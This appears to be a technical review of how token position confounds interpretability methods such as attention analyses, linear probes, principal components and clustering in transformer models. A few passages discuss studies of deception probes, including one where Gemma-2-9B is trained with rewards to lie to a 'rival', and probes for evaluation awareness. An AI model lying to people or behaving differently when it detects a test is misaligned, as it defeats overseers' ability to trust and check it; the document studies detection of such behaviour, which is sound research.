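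### Measuring absolute position in attention scores

To find out how much absolute position affects attention, Ruscio and colleagues ran 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens through versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. For each head they took the scores (before the softmax) of 4,000 pairs of tokens and fitted two regressions. The baseline predicts the score from the offset, with a separate free value for every offset:

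$$\text{score}(i,j)=f(i-j)+\varepsilon.$$

The full regression adds $i$ and $j$ as predictors. The leakage of absolute position is the improvement,

$$\Delta R^2=R^2_{\text{full}}-R^2_{\text{base}}.$$

If the offset explains 60% of the variance in a head's scores and the full regression explains 65%, $\Delta R^2$ is 0.05. The baseline needs a separate value for every offset because rotary scores oscillate with offset. A straight-line baseline would miss the oscillation, and the full regression could then attribute some of that variation to absolute position.

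The leakage is small on average, between 0.014 and 0.018 in the three models below, but individual heads reach 0.05 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. In Llama, the average is about the same on random tokens as on ordinary text, so it doesn't come from patterns in ordinary text.

Ruscio and colleagues then altered the attention computation without retraining the models. The bidirectional ablation removes the causal mask. Identity-RoPE sets all the rotations to zero, and scrambled-RoPE shuffles the rotation speeds among the pairs. The table shows the average $\Delta R^2$ for each ablation.

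| Model | Unmodified | Bidirectional | Identity-RoPE | Scrambled-RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 0.0413 | 0.0388 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 0.0496 | 0.0370 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 0.0391 | 0.0386 |

Removing the mask eliminates most of the leakage. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part that disappears to the softmax denominator and the rest to position information in the residual stream.

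Interfering with the rotations raises the leakage two- to threefold, which they interpret as position content in the queries and keys that the rotation normally obscures. I think this interpretation calls for caution because $\Delta R^2$ is a share of the variance. Switching off the rotation also removes variation due to the offset, so the share could rise without any more position information getting through. They also describe scrambling as destroying the offset rule, but the proof above works for any set of speeds. If queries and keys use the same shuffled speeds, the rule still holds, but the speeds no longer match the trained weights.

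The leakage is concentrated in the first 25 tokens. For queries at indices 0 to 4, $\Delta R^2$ is between 0.25 and 0.31. It drops to about a quarter of that for indices 5 to 11, then halves for indices 12 to 24, and is 0.003 by the end of the passage. We would expect this decline from the softmax denominator. But among the first five queries, the first token is the key in 5 of the 15 possible pairs, so unusual scores for that token could produce much of the same pattern.

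An experiment on the start token fits this. With the mask removed, the leakage at the first five queries in Llama-3.2-3B was 0.115. Replacing the start token's embedding with that of a random token reduced it to 0.068, a drop of 40%. Replacing the start token's activation at layer 11 with an average from the middle of the text reduced leakage by 22%. Doing this at every layer raised leakage by 28%, which Ruscio and colleagues attribute to variation between prompts that the replacement introduces. The 40% drop applies only to the first five queries with the mask off, not to everything Llama represents about position. Without the mask, the start token can also attend to later tokens, so the experiment doesn't directly test the fixed activation the start token has in normal use.

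The three models also differ in how much leakage survives the removal of the mask. Overall, 35% survives in Llama, 9% in Qwen and 12% in Mistral. Layer by layer, however, Ruscio and colleagues report 50 to 70% in Llama, 15 to 30% in Qwen, and a rise from about 50% to about 90% in Mistral. These figures are inconsistent, because the overall percentage should be a weighted average of the layer percentages, and numbers of 50 or more can't average 12. Ruscio and colleagues base their explanations on the layer figures, suggesting that Qwen's adjusted rotation speeds suppress position in the stream and that Mistral's sliding window (each token attends only to recent ones) lets position accumulate. But Qwen is also the only one of the three without a start token, which could explain its low value just as well. In the Llama family, the surviving share rises from 18% at 1 billion parameters to 35%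 at 3 billion and 36% at 8 billion, while the total leakage hardly changes.

The split between mask and stream treats their contributions as additive, although the mask also affects the stream. The softmax comes after the scores, so its denominator can't affect the scores in its own layer. It can only affect later scores, by changing the attention weights, which change what the head adds to the stream. Removing the mask must therefore also remove some of the position information in the stream. The ablation still shows that most of the leakage depends on the mask, directly or indirectly.

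$\Delta R^2$ describes attention scores, not how well a probe could predict token index from the residual stream. Projecting a fitted position direction out of the stream barely changed $\Delta R^2$. A head can have a tiny $\Delta R^2$ while a probe on the same layer predicts token index well, or the other way round.

### A mask without an encoding

In left-to-right models without position encodings, nearby tokens have similar activations even before training. Zuo and colleagues also trained six-layer models of this kind to add, reverse, search and reorder strings of digits. After training, the pattern was strongest around the second and third layers and weaker after that. On the reordering task, the nearer of two tokens had the more similar activations 98% of the time after layer 2 and 76% of the time after layer 6.

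They then trained small neural networks as probes to predict token index on strings of the digits 5 to 9, and tested them on strings of the digits 0 to 4. The probe did badly on the raw activations of an untrained model. A probe that received only the cosine similarity between each activation and the last token's activation did much better.

In an untrained model, the activations reflect the order of tokens within each text, but no direction represents "index 20" in all texts. Each activation is roughly an average of the tokens so far, so its direction depends on which tokens the text contains. A clustering method applied to one long text could therefore sort its tokens by position, even though no probe could predict their index in a new text.

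### Rotation without a mask

Models that attend in both directions show what the rotation does by itself. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained small six-layer models to fill in blanks in text, then fitted linear probes to predict token index in 512-token documents. With learned position vectors, the probe explained 99% of the variance in token index at the first two layers. With a rotary encoding, it explained at most 32% at any layer and only 6% at the last.

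A token's place within its own sentence was much easier to decode, and the probe explained up to 73% of its variance in the rotary model. Lequeu and colleagues also built a model that keeps position and content in separate dimensions, and its content dimensions contained all of this within-sentence information. Presumably grammar and punctuation reveal whether a sentence is starting or about to end. A researcher who finds "position" in a rotary stream may therefore have found information that can be inferred from the words themselves.

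Vision transformers are another case of rotation without a mask. They cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) compares models with learned position vectors and rotary models on a 14 by 14 grid of patches. The rotary models turn half of the pairs by an angle proportional to the patch's row and the other half by an angle proportional to its column. The researchers shuffled the contents of the patches before probing for position, so that the probes couldn't rely on the sky being at the top.

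After four blocks, the probes on the rotary models identified rows and columns with 95 to 100% accuracy at the border of the image, but only 14 to 56% in the interior, where chance is 7%. With the rotations switched off, accuracy fell to chance everywhere. The rotation provides only offsets, so absolute position needs a reference point, which in these models is the edge of the image. A patch at the left edge has no neighbours to its left, so a head that attends to left neighbours produces a different output there. In a left-to-right language model, the mask creates a similar edge at the first token.

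Mannes and colleagues also switched off all rotations in only the first six of the twelve blocks. By the last block, the models had recovered 50 to 71% of the lost spatial structure. But in the models with learned vectors, the structure never returned after the researchers deleted the latents that carried it. If rotary language models behave like the vision models, removing position at one layer won't keep it out of later layers.

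One of their models uses both encodings at once. Removing its rotations slightly raised a probe's accuracy at identifying the exact patch, from 85.1% to 88.6%, but lowered image recognition accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. The model clearly needs the rotations, which a position probe would not show.

### Probes on rotary language models

Few studies have directly measured the residual stream of rotary language models. Song and Zhong's comparison of Llama 2 with GPT-2 is still among the most useful. A more recent study concerns multi-head latent attention, the scheme used in DeepSeek-V2 and V3. This scheme compresses each token's activation into a short vector, from which all heads compute their values and most of each key. Position enters through a small extra part of each key, which the model computes directly from the stream and rotates.

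S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter model of this type in *Through the Bottleneck*. They divided 128-token passages into 16 bins and trained linear probes to predict a token's bin. At layer 12, the probes were 37.2% accurate on the residual stream and 21.7% accurate on the compressed vector, compared with 6.25% by chance. Accuracy on the compressed vector is about three and a half times chance, so the compression reduces position information without removing it. The paper nonetheless describes this vector as containing only content and its position accuracy as near chance.

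The 37.2% may overstate how much the model represents about position. The passages come from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that tend to begin alike, so a probe could identify an opening by its words. S and colleagues don't report a test on shuffled or random tokens, which would show whether this happened. Even if the figure reflects position alone, it comes from one small model whose stream allows only a rough guess at the index, and the probe usually picks the wrong bin.

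### Do rotary frequencies leave periodic traces in the stream?

Rotary scores are sums of waves in the offset between two tokens. A periodic signal in the residual stream would have to be periodic in the absolute index instead, so the rotary formula doesn't imply that a rotary model's stream contains anything like the helix formed by GPT-2's position vectors.

The softmax denominator could convert one into the other, but only weakly. Take a head whose unnormalised weights rise and fall every ten tokens:

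$$\exp f(d)=1+0.9\cos(2\pi d/10).$$

The denominator at index $i$ is then $i+1$ plus a ripple that stays between about −1 and 2, because the cosines cancel over each full turn. The ripple adds at most about 2 to 21 at index 20, and to 1,001 at index 1,000. So one would expect a periodic trace near the start of a text that soon fades, unless later layers amplify it or build a separate periodic code.

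No one seems to have published a test of this on the stream itself. Cheng and colleagues analyse waves in the attention scores. *Phase Structure in Rotary Attention* (2026) treats whether activations can be usefully described in terms of phases as a separate question from rotary attention, and it proposes a method without showing that such traces exist. In a vision model with learned position vectors, Mannes and colleagues found about 20 sparse autoencoder latents that tile the image grid. They found nothing comparable in rotary models, but this is weak evidence against neat position codes in rotary streams because their autoencoder distorted the rotary activations.

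The claim is still an untested conjecture, but a direct test would be easy. One could average a model's activations at each position over many texts, compute the spectrum of the resulting curve, and look for peaks at the model's rotary frequencies. If the claim is right, the peaks should move in a similar model with a different rotary base.

### Which encodings current models use

Many recent open-weight models no longer apply the same rotary encoding in every layer. In *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), Enouen and Galhotra compare 22 models from eight families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Several alternate local layers, where a token attends only to a window of recent tokens, with global layers, where it attends to the whole text so far.

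| Models | Position encoding |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 | The same rotary encoding in every layer |
| Gemma 3 | Rotary in every layer, with a base of 10,000 in local layers and 1,000,000 in global ones |
| Gemma 4 | Similar to Gemma 3, but the global layers leave some pairs unrotated |
| SmolLM3, Command R7B | Rotary in three layers out of four, and no encoding in the fourth |

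According to Enouen and Galhotra, Llama 4 and MAI-Thinking-1 follow the same trend. A layer without a positional encoding can get position only from the mask or from what earlier layers have added to the stream.

Whether a model uses the same rotary encoding in every layer affects how it retrieves information. Enouen and Galhotra gave models lists, such as objects in labelled boxes, and asked which box held a given object. They then copied in an activation from a second prompt, designed so that the new answer would show whether the model had relied on the item's place in the list or on the object and box themselves. Place in the list was the most common basis for the answer in every model with the same rotary encoding throughout. In every model that varies its encoding across layers, one of the content-based mechanisms was more common than place. Reliance on place ranged from 22% of classified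 answers in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to 65% in Qwen2.5-72B.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also tested three 665-million-parameter models with the same training settings. The ratio of place-based to content-based answers was 0.30 with rotary encoding and global attention in every layer, and 0.40 when half of the layers used local attention instead. It was 0.14 when, in addition, the remaining global layers had no rotary encoding. Linear probes suggest that this last model forms weaker representations of an item's place in the list.

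An item's place in a list isn't its token index, since the third item may be at index 12 or 300. Still, the result suggests that position signals vary among current models, and that a position confound in Llama 3.1 might be weaker or absent in Command R7B.

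## How a linear probe learns token index instead of its label

Training a linear probe means searching for the direction in the activations that best predicts the labels. Any signal that improves the prediction can contribute to that direction, whether it comes from the meaning of the text or from position. If the label correlates with token index, the best direction usually includes some positional signal.

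### The best readout

Suppose a label $y$ is +1 for half of the tokens and −1 for the other half. Let $t$ be the token index, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between $t$ and $y$. A simple model of an activation has a position part, a content part and noise:

$$h=\alpha\,t\,u+\beta\,y\,v+\varepsilon.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the two parts, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The content part is whatever the model represents about the property the researcher wants to detect.

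The best linear readout $w\cdot h$ has the smallest average squared difference from $y$. Only its weights along $u$ and $v$ matter, since all other directions contain nothing but noise. Setting the derivatives of the error to zero gives

$$(\alpha^2+\sigma^2)\,w_u+\alpha\beta\rho\,w_v=\alpha\rho,\qquad \alpha\beta\rho\,w_u+(\beta^2+\sigma^2)\,w_v=\beta,$$

and the solution is

$$w_u=\frac{\alpha\rho\,\sigma^2}{D},\qquad w_v=\frac{\beta\,[\sigma^2+\alpha^2(1-\rho^2)]}{D},\qquad D=(\alpha^2+\sigma^2)(\beta^2+\sigma^2)-\alpha^2\beta^2\rho^2.$$

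If the content part is absent, $\beta=0$ and the weights become

$$w_u=\frac{\alpha\rho}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2},\qquad w_v=0.$$

The probe reads only position if the content part is absent. Even when the content part is present, the weight on position is nonzero unless $\alpha$, $\rho$ or $\sigma$ is zero, because noise makes the content reading unreliable and position helps correct it.

Real probes will often mix content and token index in this way. With $\alpha=3$, $\beta=\sigma=1$ and $\rho=0.65$, the content part moves the score by 0.38 in either direction, and one standard deviation of token index moves it by 0.36.

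Most researchers train probes by logistic regression, which gives somewhat different weights, but position still helps it predict the label. The position part of a real activation follows a curve, but a linear probe only needs one direction along which the average activation changes with index, such as the direction in which GPT-2's helix climbs. In a rotary model $\alpha$ is probably smaller, but how much the probe relies on position depends on the size of $\alpha$ relative to the noise.

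### An example with 75% accuracy

Suppose a researcher wants to detect doubt. Her 1,000 confident tokens are spread evenly over indices 1 to 60, and her 1,000 doubtful tokens over indices 31 to 90. A rule that uses only the index can label tokens "confident" up to index 45 and "doubtful" after that.

| Indices | Confident tokens | Doubtful tokens | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
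| 31–60 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 61–90 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The rule classifies 1,500 of 2,000 tokens correctly (75%). No other rule based on index does better, because the two classes are equally common at every index in the middle row. A probe trained on activations that contain no information about doubt could approach 75% if the position component were strong enough.

Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a random positive token scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. Scoring tokens by index alone gives an AUROC of 0.875 here, because the doubtful token has the higher index unless both tokens are in the middle row. That happens a quarter of the time, and then the chances are even.

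### Why held-out texts don't reveal the problem

Researchers normally test a probe on texts held out of training. If those texts come from the same source, doubt appears at the same indices as before, and the index rule is again right 75% of the time. A larger test set only makes the 75% estimate more precise.

The rule fails when the layout changes. If a 60-token system prompt comes before every text, all the text's tokens have indices above 60, so the rule labels them all "doubtful" and its accuracy falls to 50%. Its AUROC stays at 0.875 because the shift preserves the order of the scores. If the doubtful passages in a new source instead come first, at indices 1 to 60, and the confident ones are at 31 to 90, accuracy falls to 25% and AUROC to 0.125.

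The mixed probe above has the same weakness. In this example, the 60-token system prompt shifts each token's index by about 2.6 standard deviations. If the position part keeps rising at the same rate, this shift adds about 0.94 to every score, more than the content part can offset. Most of the confident tokens therefore end up on the wrong side of the threshold, even though the probe detects some doubt.

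### How labels come to track position

Linear probes probably learn token index most often through differences in text length. Researchers who label whole texts often read the activation at the final token, and the index of that token is the length of the text minus one. Any difference in length between the classes is then a difference in position. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that wrong answers from language models tend to be longer than correct ones, and that length alone often identifies them as well as more sophisticated methods do. In deception datasets, the instruction to play a lying character can make the dishonest prompts longer.

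Other labels, such as "conclusion" or "final answer", naturally occur near the end. Chat templates, which add fixed tokens around each message, can also make token index correlate with the label. If only the deceptive examples have a system prompt, it shifts every later token in them to a higher index. A label that applies to one speaker also depends on whose turn it is. If the persuader always speaks first in a dataset of debates, a probe for persuasion could succeed by distinguishing odd turns from even ones.

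### Othello: black or white, mine or yours

Transformers trained on the board game Othello show what happens when a label depends on whose turn it is. Two players take turns placing black and white discs, and the model's only input is the list of moves, with one token per move. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes on such a model's activations to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and small neural networks did well, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

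Neel Nanda and colleagues then changed the labels, training linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). These probes were highly accurate.

The two sets of labels differ only by the parity of the token index, that is, whether it is even or odd. The players alternate, so parity determines whose turn it is, except after a player has had to pass. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $q$ be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The colour of a disc is then

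$$k=m\,q,$$

with +1 for black. If $q$ is +1 and −1 equally often and independent of $m$, the average of $k\cdot m=q$ is zero, and so is the average of $k\cdot q=m$ if each player owns about half of the discs. Colour is therefore uncorrelated with ownership and with parity, although the two together determine it. A weighted sum of $m$ and $q$ cannot reproduce their product.

If a researcher trained a colour probe only on Black's turns, $k$ would equal $m$ in all the data. The probe would seem to detect black discs almost perfectly, but on White's turns it would call nearly every black disc white and nearly every white disc black.

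Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found the same kind of reversal in a probe for truth. Gemma-2-9B was given a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, which it had to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained the model with rewards until it lied to the rival every time, then trained a truth probe on conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are identical, so the probe could have learned either, and its low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the bit was still decodable. This second probe had about twice as many examples, which may explain part of the gain.

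A companion experiment used one prompt with Llama-3.1-8B. It compared two truth probes, one trained on that prompt and one trained on a different prompt. Both were perfect on held-out conversations with the ally. With the rival, the first probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986. Position had no role in either experiment, but a label that agrees with token index throughout the training data creates the same ambiguity.

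### The choice of token

A probe's accuracy also depends on which token the researcher reads. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a rotary model, represents short-term and long-term choices. Each prompt combined a question with one of two answers, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" (short-term) or "Culture-building and capability development" (long-term). They first read the last token of the prompt, which was always a newline from the chat template, and then the last token of the answer text.

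| | Template newline | Last answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | about 93% | 99.2% |
| Length of the steering vector | 2.62 | 30.30 |

The steering vector is the average activation for long-term answers minus the average for short-term answers. Researchers add such a vector to the residual stream to shift the model's choices.

We can learn very little about token index from this improvement. In Qwen's template, the newline always comes five tokens after the last answer token, so the index has the same correlation with the label at both places. A difference in the data's position confound therefore can't explain the change. A more likely explanation is that the newline contains only what attention has brought there, while the last answer token also reflects a word of the answer itself. The probe was already about 80% accurate at the earliest layer, which fits this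 explanation.

Activations may be larger at the answer token, and the steering vector there may include differences in vocabulary, so its greater length doesn't mean that the model represents time preference ten times as strongly at that token. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the shorter vector as essentially noise, but this is hard to reconcile with a probe that was right 93% of the time at the same token as that vector.

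The result also doesn't rule out a length confound at both tokens. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had language models score each pair of answers on several criteria, including similar length, and revised or discarded pairs with a low average score. So a pair could pass with somewhat unequal lengths, and in the example above the long-term answer is about a third longer. Probes they trained on shuffled labels were right about half of the time, but shuffling breaks the label's connection with length as well as with meaning, so this control can't distinguish the two.

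Template tokens can be a reasonable choice. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at the token that ends the user's turn to predict how much Gemma-3-27B prefers a task. They chose the token and layer on held-out data, and the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's preferences on new tasks. To measure those preferences, they offered the model two tasks at a time in random order, so a task couldn't get a high score just by coming first. The probe also did better than one trained on the output of a separate text encoder, which processes the same text and presumably registers some of its length, so length is unlikely to explain the whole result.

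*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when a model writes freely, activations at the last token often reflect repetition or drift from the question, and it uses the last token of the first sentence instead. This choice may also reduce confounding by total answer length, though the length of the first sentence could still be a confound.

### Hallucination detectors

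Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there, and these hallucinations tend to come late in the description. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check for position. It tested seven detection methods on six models with 5,000 images, and compared them with a score that was just the object's token index in the caption. Averaged over the models, the token index had an AUROC of 0.797, and the best method had 0.813.

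A high score for the index doesn't prove that the other methods rely on it. So Chen and colleagues deleted all the sentences before an object and recalculated its hallucination score. This moves the object earlier in the text but also removes information, so in a second version they replaced the deleted sentences with uninformative text. They compared the two versions to find what share of the drop in score was due to position. The table shows the five methods that use internal signals, for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

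| What the method measures | AUROC | Share of the drop due to position |
|---|---|---|
| How well the image patches alone predict the object | 0.748 | Score does not drop |
| Similarity between the word and the image patches | 0.823 | 20% |
| Similarity to the image patches and to the end of the prompt | 0.828 | 67% |
| Attention from the word to the image | 0.814 | 93% |
| Attention from the word to the caption so far | 0.834 | 98% |
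| Token index alone | 0.832 | – |

These methods are fixed formulas, so they can't have learned position through training. The two attention methods probably depend on position because attention weights add up to 1. As the caption gets longer, more attention can go to earlier words, leaving less for the image.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the image with a blank grey one while keeping the caption. The attention methods performed almost as well as before, so they were hardly using the image. In another test, the model had to describe the least obvious objects first, which moved many hallucinations to the start of the caption. Both attention methods fell nearly to chance, while the other three methods did better.

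Text-only detectors have had milder problems. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests a confidence score taken from the first token of an answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score's correlation with answer length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models. Wrong answers tend to be longer and less confident, and controlling for correctness reduced the correlation to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, it remained at −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral. Length therefore explains little of the score on PopQA but may contribute on TriviaQA.

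Position within a hallucinated phrase also affects how well its tokens can be detected. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) reports that measures of the model's uncertainty detect the first token of such a phrase with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but detect later tokens only slightly better than chance. A detector's overall score therefore depends on how many later tokens the test set includes.

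### Deception and evaluation awareness

*Rift* (2026) proposes detecting lies with a measure related to the rank of the matrix of residual-stream activations, roughly the number of independent directions they occupy. The measure rises with text length, and the prompts that told the model to lie were longer. To check for this, *Rift* pads the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:" until the lengths match. On 20 geographical facts, the measure separated honest from lying prompts perfectly with and without padding. Its average was 49% higher for lies than for honest answers before padding and 33% higher after, so length accounted for about a third of the gap.

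*Rift* concludes that the remaining gap is about deception, but the padding only rules out a difference in token count as the full explanation. Padding with a repeated word adds much less variety to a text than instructions for playing a character, and variety could also affect the rank.

Matching length also leaves other confounds in place when a probe is meant to detect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat prompts. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat prompts 113, so Devbunova selected chat prompts with the same distribution of lengths as the questions, using 1,076 of each. The probe was almost perfect on these prompts. But it classified 94.5%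 of ordinary requests as evaluations after a language model rewrote them in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, and none of the conversational test prompts. The probe had learned the format of the questions, and length could not have been the main cause of its results.

Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly classified every conversational test prompt. However, the held-out prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts. The conversational ones all came from one dialogue dataset and were shorter than the others, so the probe could have identified them by length or style.

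### Agents that call tools

*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) gives the clearest case of a linear probe that predicts its label better than position does. Sun and Kazakov ran Qwen3-32B, which uses rotary position embeddings, as a customer-service agent that looks up orders and accounts by calling external tools. Some calls need the result of an earlier one, as when the agent finds a customer's number and uses it to fetch an order. The probe's task was to predict, from the activations at two calls, whether the later call used the earlier one's output.

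Order alone predicts dependencies between tool calls well. A classifier that used only the positions of the two calls, the distance between them and the total number of calls had an AUROC of 0.792 on 1,129 pairs. The probe reached 0.869, and adding the order information did not improve it. The probe's advantage of 0.077 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.127) shrank to 0.041 against a stronger classifier that also used the tools' names. The activations therefore contain information about dependencies beyond order, but the order-only classifier achieved nearly four fifths of the probe's improvement over chance without them.

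Sun and Kazakov repeated the comparison on other benchmarks. The probe kept an advantage on three benchmarks where the agent acts step by step and later calls build on earlier results. It had no advantage on a benchmark where the agent plans all its calls at once, because call order already predicts which calls depend on each other.

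## How principal components and clusters come to sort tokens by position

Principal component analysis and k-means use no labels, so position can dominate their results even in a perfectly balanced dataset if it makes tokens differ more than anything else does. A linear probe, by contrast, learns token index only if the labels correlate with it.

### Position and content in the distance between tokens

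Treat an activation as the sum of a position part and a content part, $h=p+c$. The squared distance between two tokens is

$$|h_1-h_2|^2=|p_1-p_2|^2+|c_1-c_2|^2+2\,(p_1-p_2)\cdot(c_1-c_2).$$

If position and content are orthogonal, as they nearly are in GPT-2, the last term is zero. The squared distance is then a position term plus a content term, and k-means groups tokens by whichever separates them more.

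For example, take four tokens, two from texts about cooking and two from texts about sport. The topic coordinate is −1 for cooking and 1 for sport. Each topic has one early token, with a position coordinate of −3, and one late token, with a position coordinate of 3. K-means with two clusters groups the tokens to minimize the total squared distance from each token to its cluster's center.

| Grouping | Total squared distance |
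|---|---|
| Early tokens, late tokens | 4 |
| One token alone, the other three together | 26.7 |
| Cooking tokens, sport tokens | 36 |
| Early cooking with late sport, late cooking with early sport | 40 |

The best grouping separates early tokens from late ones and mixes the topics. The variance is 9 along position and 1 along topic, so the first principal component is also position and accounts for 90% of the total.

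K-means can still find the topics by luck. If both centers start on the early tokens, each attracts the late token of its own topic, and the algorithm stops. The same happens in reverse if both start on the late tokens, so two of the six possible starting pairs give the split by topic. But researchers usually run k-means many times and keep the result with the smallest total squared distance between tokens and their centers, which here is the split by position.

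K-means can separate tokens by position even when position accounts for a small share of the variance in the activations. Suppose the content consists of 100 independent features, each with its own direction and a value of −1 or 1. Each feature contributes 1 unit of variance, and position contributes 9. Position then accounts for 9/109, or 8%, of the total. Splitting the tokens into two clusters by position removes 9 units of variance, while splitting them by any one feature removes 1, so k-means separates them by position.

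With enough clusters, separating the topics leaves a smaller average squared distance than dividing by position alone. Suppose the position coordinate is spread evenly over a range, with variance 9 as before. Cutting the range into $m$ equal pieces leaves a variance of $9/m^2$ within each. With four clusters, cutting the range into four pieces leaves an average squared distance of 9/16 + 1 = 1.56, which is less than the 9/4 = 2.25 left by separating the topics and cutting each in two. With six clusters, cutting the range into six pieces leaves 1.25, but separating the topics and cutting each in three leaves 1.00.

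Since Song and Zhong found a strong positional component in GPT-2 and a weak one in Llama 2, we should expect PC1 on ordinary web text to follow position in GPT-2 and probably something else in Llama 2. (In either model, extreme values at the first token can dominate PC1 if the researcher doesn't leave that token out.)

If all the tokens come from one text, the topic component $\text{ctx}_c$ is the same for all of them and cancels out of every distance, while the position term stays just as large. In a narrow dataset, such as a few hundred solutions to similar mathematics problems, the topic component nearly cancels. So the risk of mistaking position for meaning is greatest when someone clusters the tokens of a single reasoning trace to find its stages.

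### Stages in a random walk

K-means will find stages even in a sequence that has none. If a point takes random steps of length 1 in a space with thousands of dimensions, the steps are almost exactly at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between its locations at times $s$ and $t$ is about $|s-t|$.

The total squared distance from $n$ points to their center equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs, divided by $n$. For $n$ consecutive locations on the walk this is

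$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s<t}(t-s)=\frac{n^2-1}{6}.$$

Any other choice of $n$ locations has a larger total because its members are further apart in time. With 100 steps and two clusters, two halves of 50 give a total of 833, runs of 20 and 80 give 1,133, and separating even from odd steps gives 1,666. The best clustering therefore cuts the walk into consecutive runs of equal length. If the steps were tokens in a reasoning trace, a researcher could easily name three such runs "setting up", "working" and "concluding".

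The residual stream also resembles a walk from layer to layer, since each layer adds a vector to what is already there. *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post, warns that if activations plotted layer by layer behave like a random walk, the researcher has found no pattern in how the layers process the data.

### Phantom oscillations

Principal components of a random walk look like waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, correct and extend an earlier analysis by Moore and Ahmed. They show that for a long walk of $n$ steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the coordinate along component $k$ at time $t$ is proportional to

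$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\frac{\pi k t}{n},$$

and component $k$ accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first three components have shares of 61%, 15% and 7%, or 83% together.

Plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth arch, because $\cos 2x=2\cos^2x-1$ is a parabola in $\cos x$. Other pairs of components give looping curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the plots matched these curves closely. If the walk also has a steady drift, the first component follows the drift and the others behave as before.

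The waves arise because the coordinates along different components have to be uncorrelated. In a sequence that changes gradually, the pattern that captures the most variance is a slow change from one end to the other. The slowest pattern uncorrelated with that one goes up and comes back down, and it becomes the second component. Each further component adds another half-wave.

This happens with smooth data in general. Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that principal component analysis produces oscillating components from signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Discussing Shinn's paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) add that very different datasets can have similar components for this reason, so one can't tell from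 the components alone where the data came from.

The effect of shifts was already known in neuroscience. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bump of activity $z(t)$, but at slightly different times. If neuron $i$ has strength $a_i$ and is early by $\tau_i$, its response is approximately

$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

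The slope $z'(t)$ goes up and then down, and it appears as a separate component even though there is only one bump. The same could happen in a transformer if some coordinates of the residual stream responded to the end of a paragraph a few tokens later than others.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) reports that in phantom oscillations, each component typically has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper checks for this pattern in a network trained on nuclear physics, whose vectors for proton numbers separate even from odd numbers. Smoothness can't produce that split, because neighbouring numbers fall on opposite sides of it.

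### What remains of GPT-2's helix

A spiral plot of position vectors therefore shows only that they change gradually with index. Three principal components account for about 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's position vectors, but this is weak evidence of further structure because three components account for 83% in a random walk. Gradual change explains other properties of the position table less easily.

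| Property | Random walk | GPT-2's position vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of the main waves | Different for each component | Two waves of the same frequency, a quarter-turn apart |
| Similarity of two vectors as the distance between them grows | Falls steadily | Falls and rises periodically |
| A single column of the table | Wanders irregularly | A wave on a slope |

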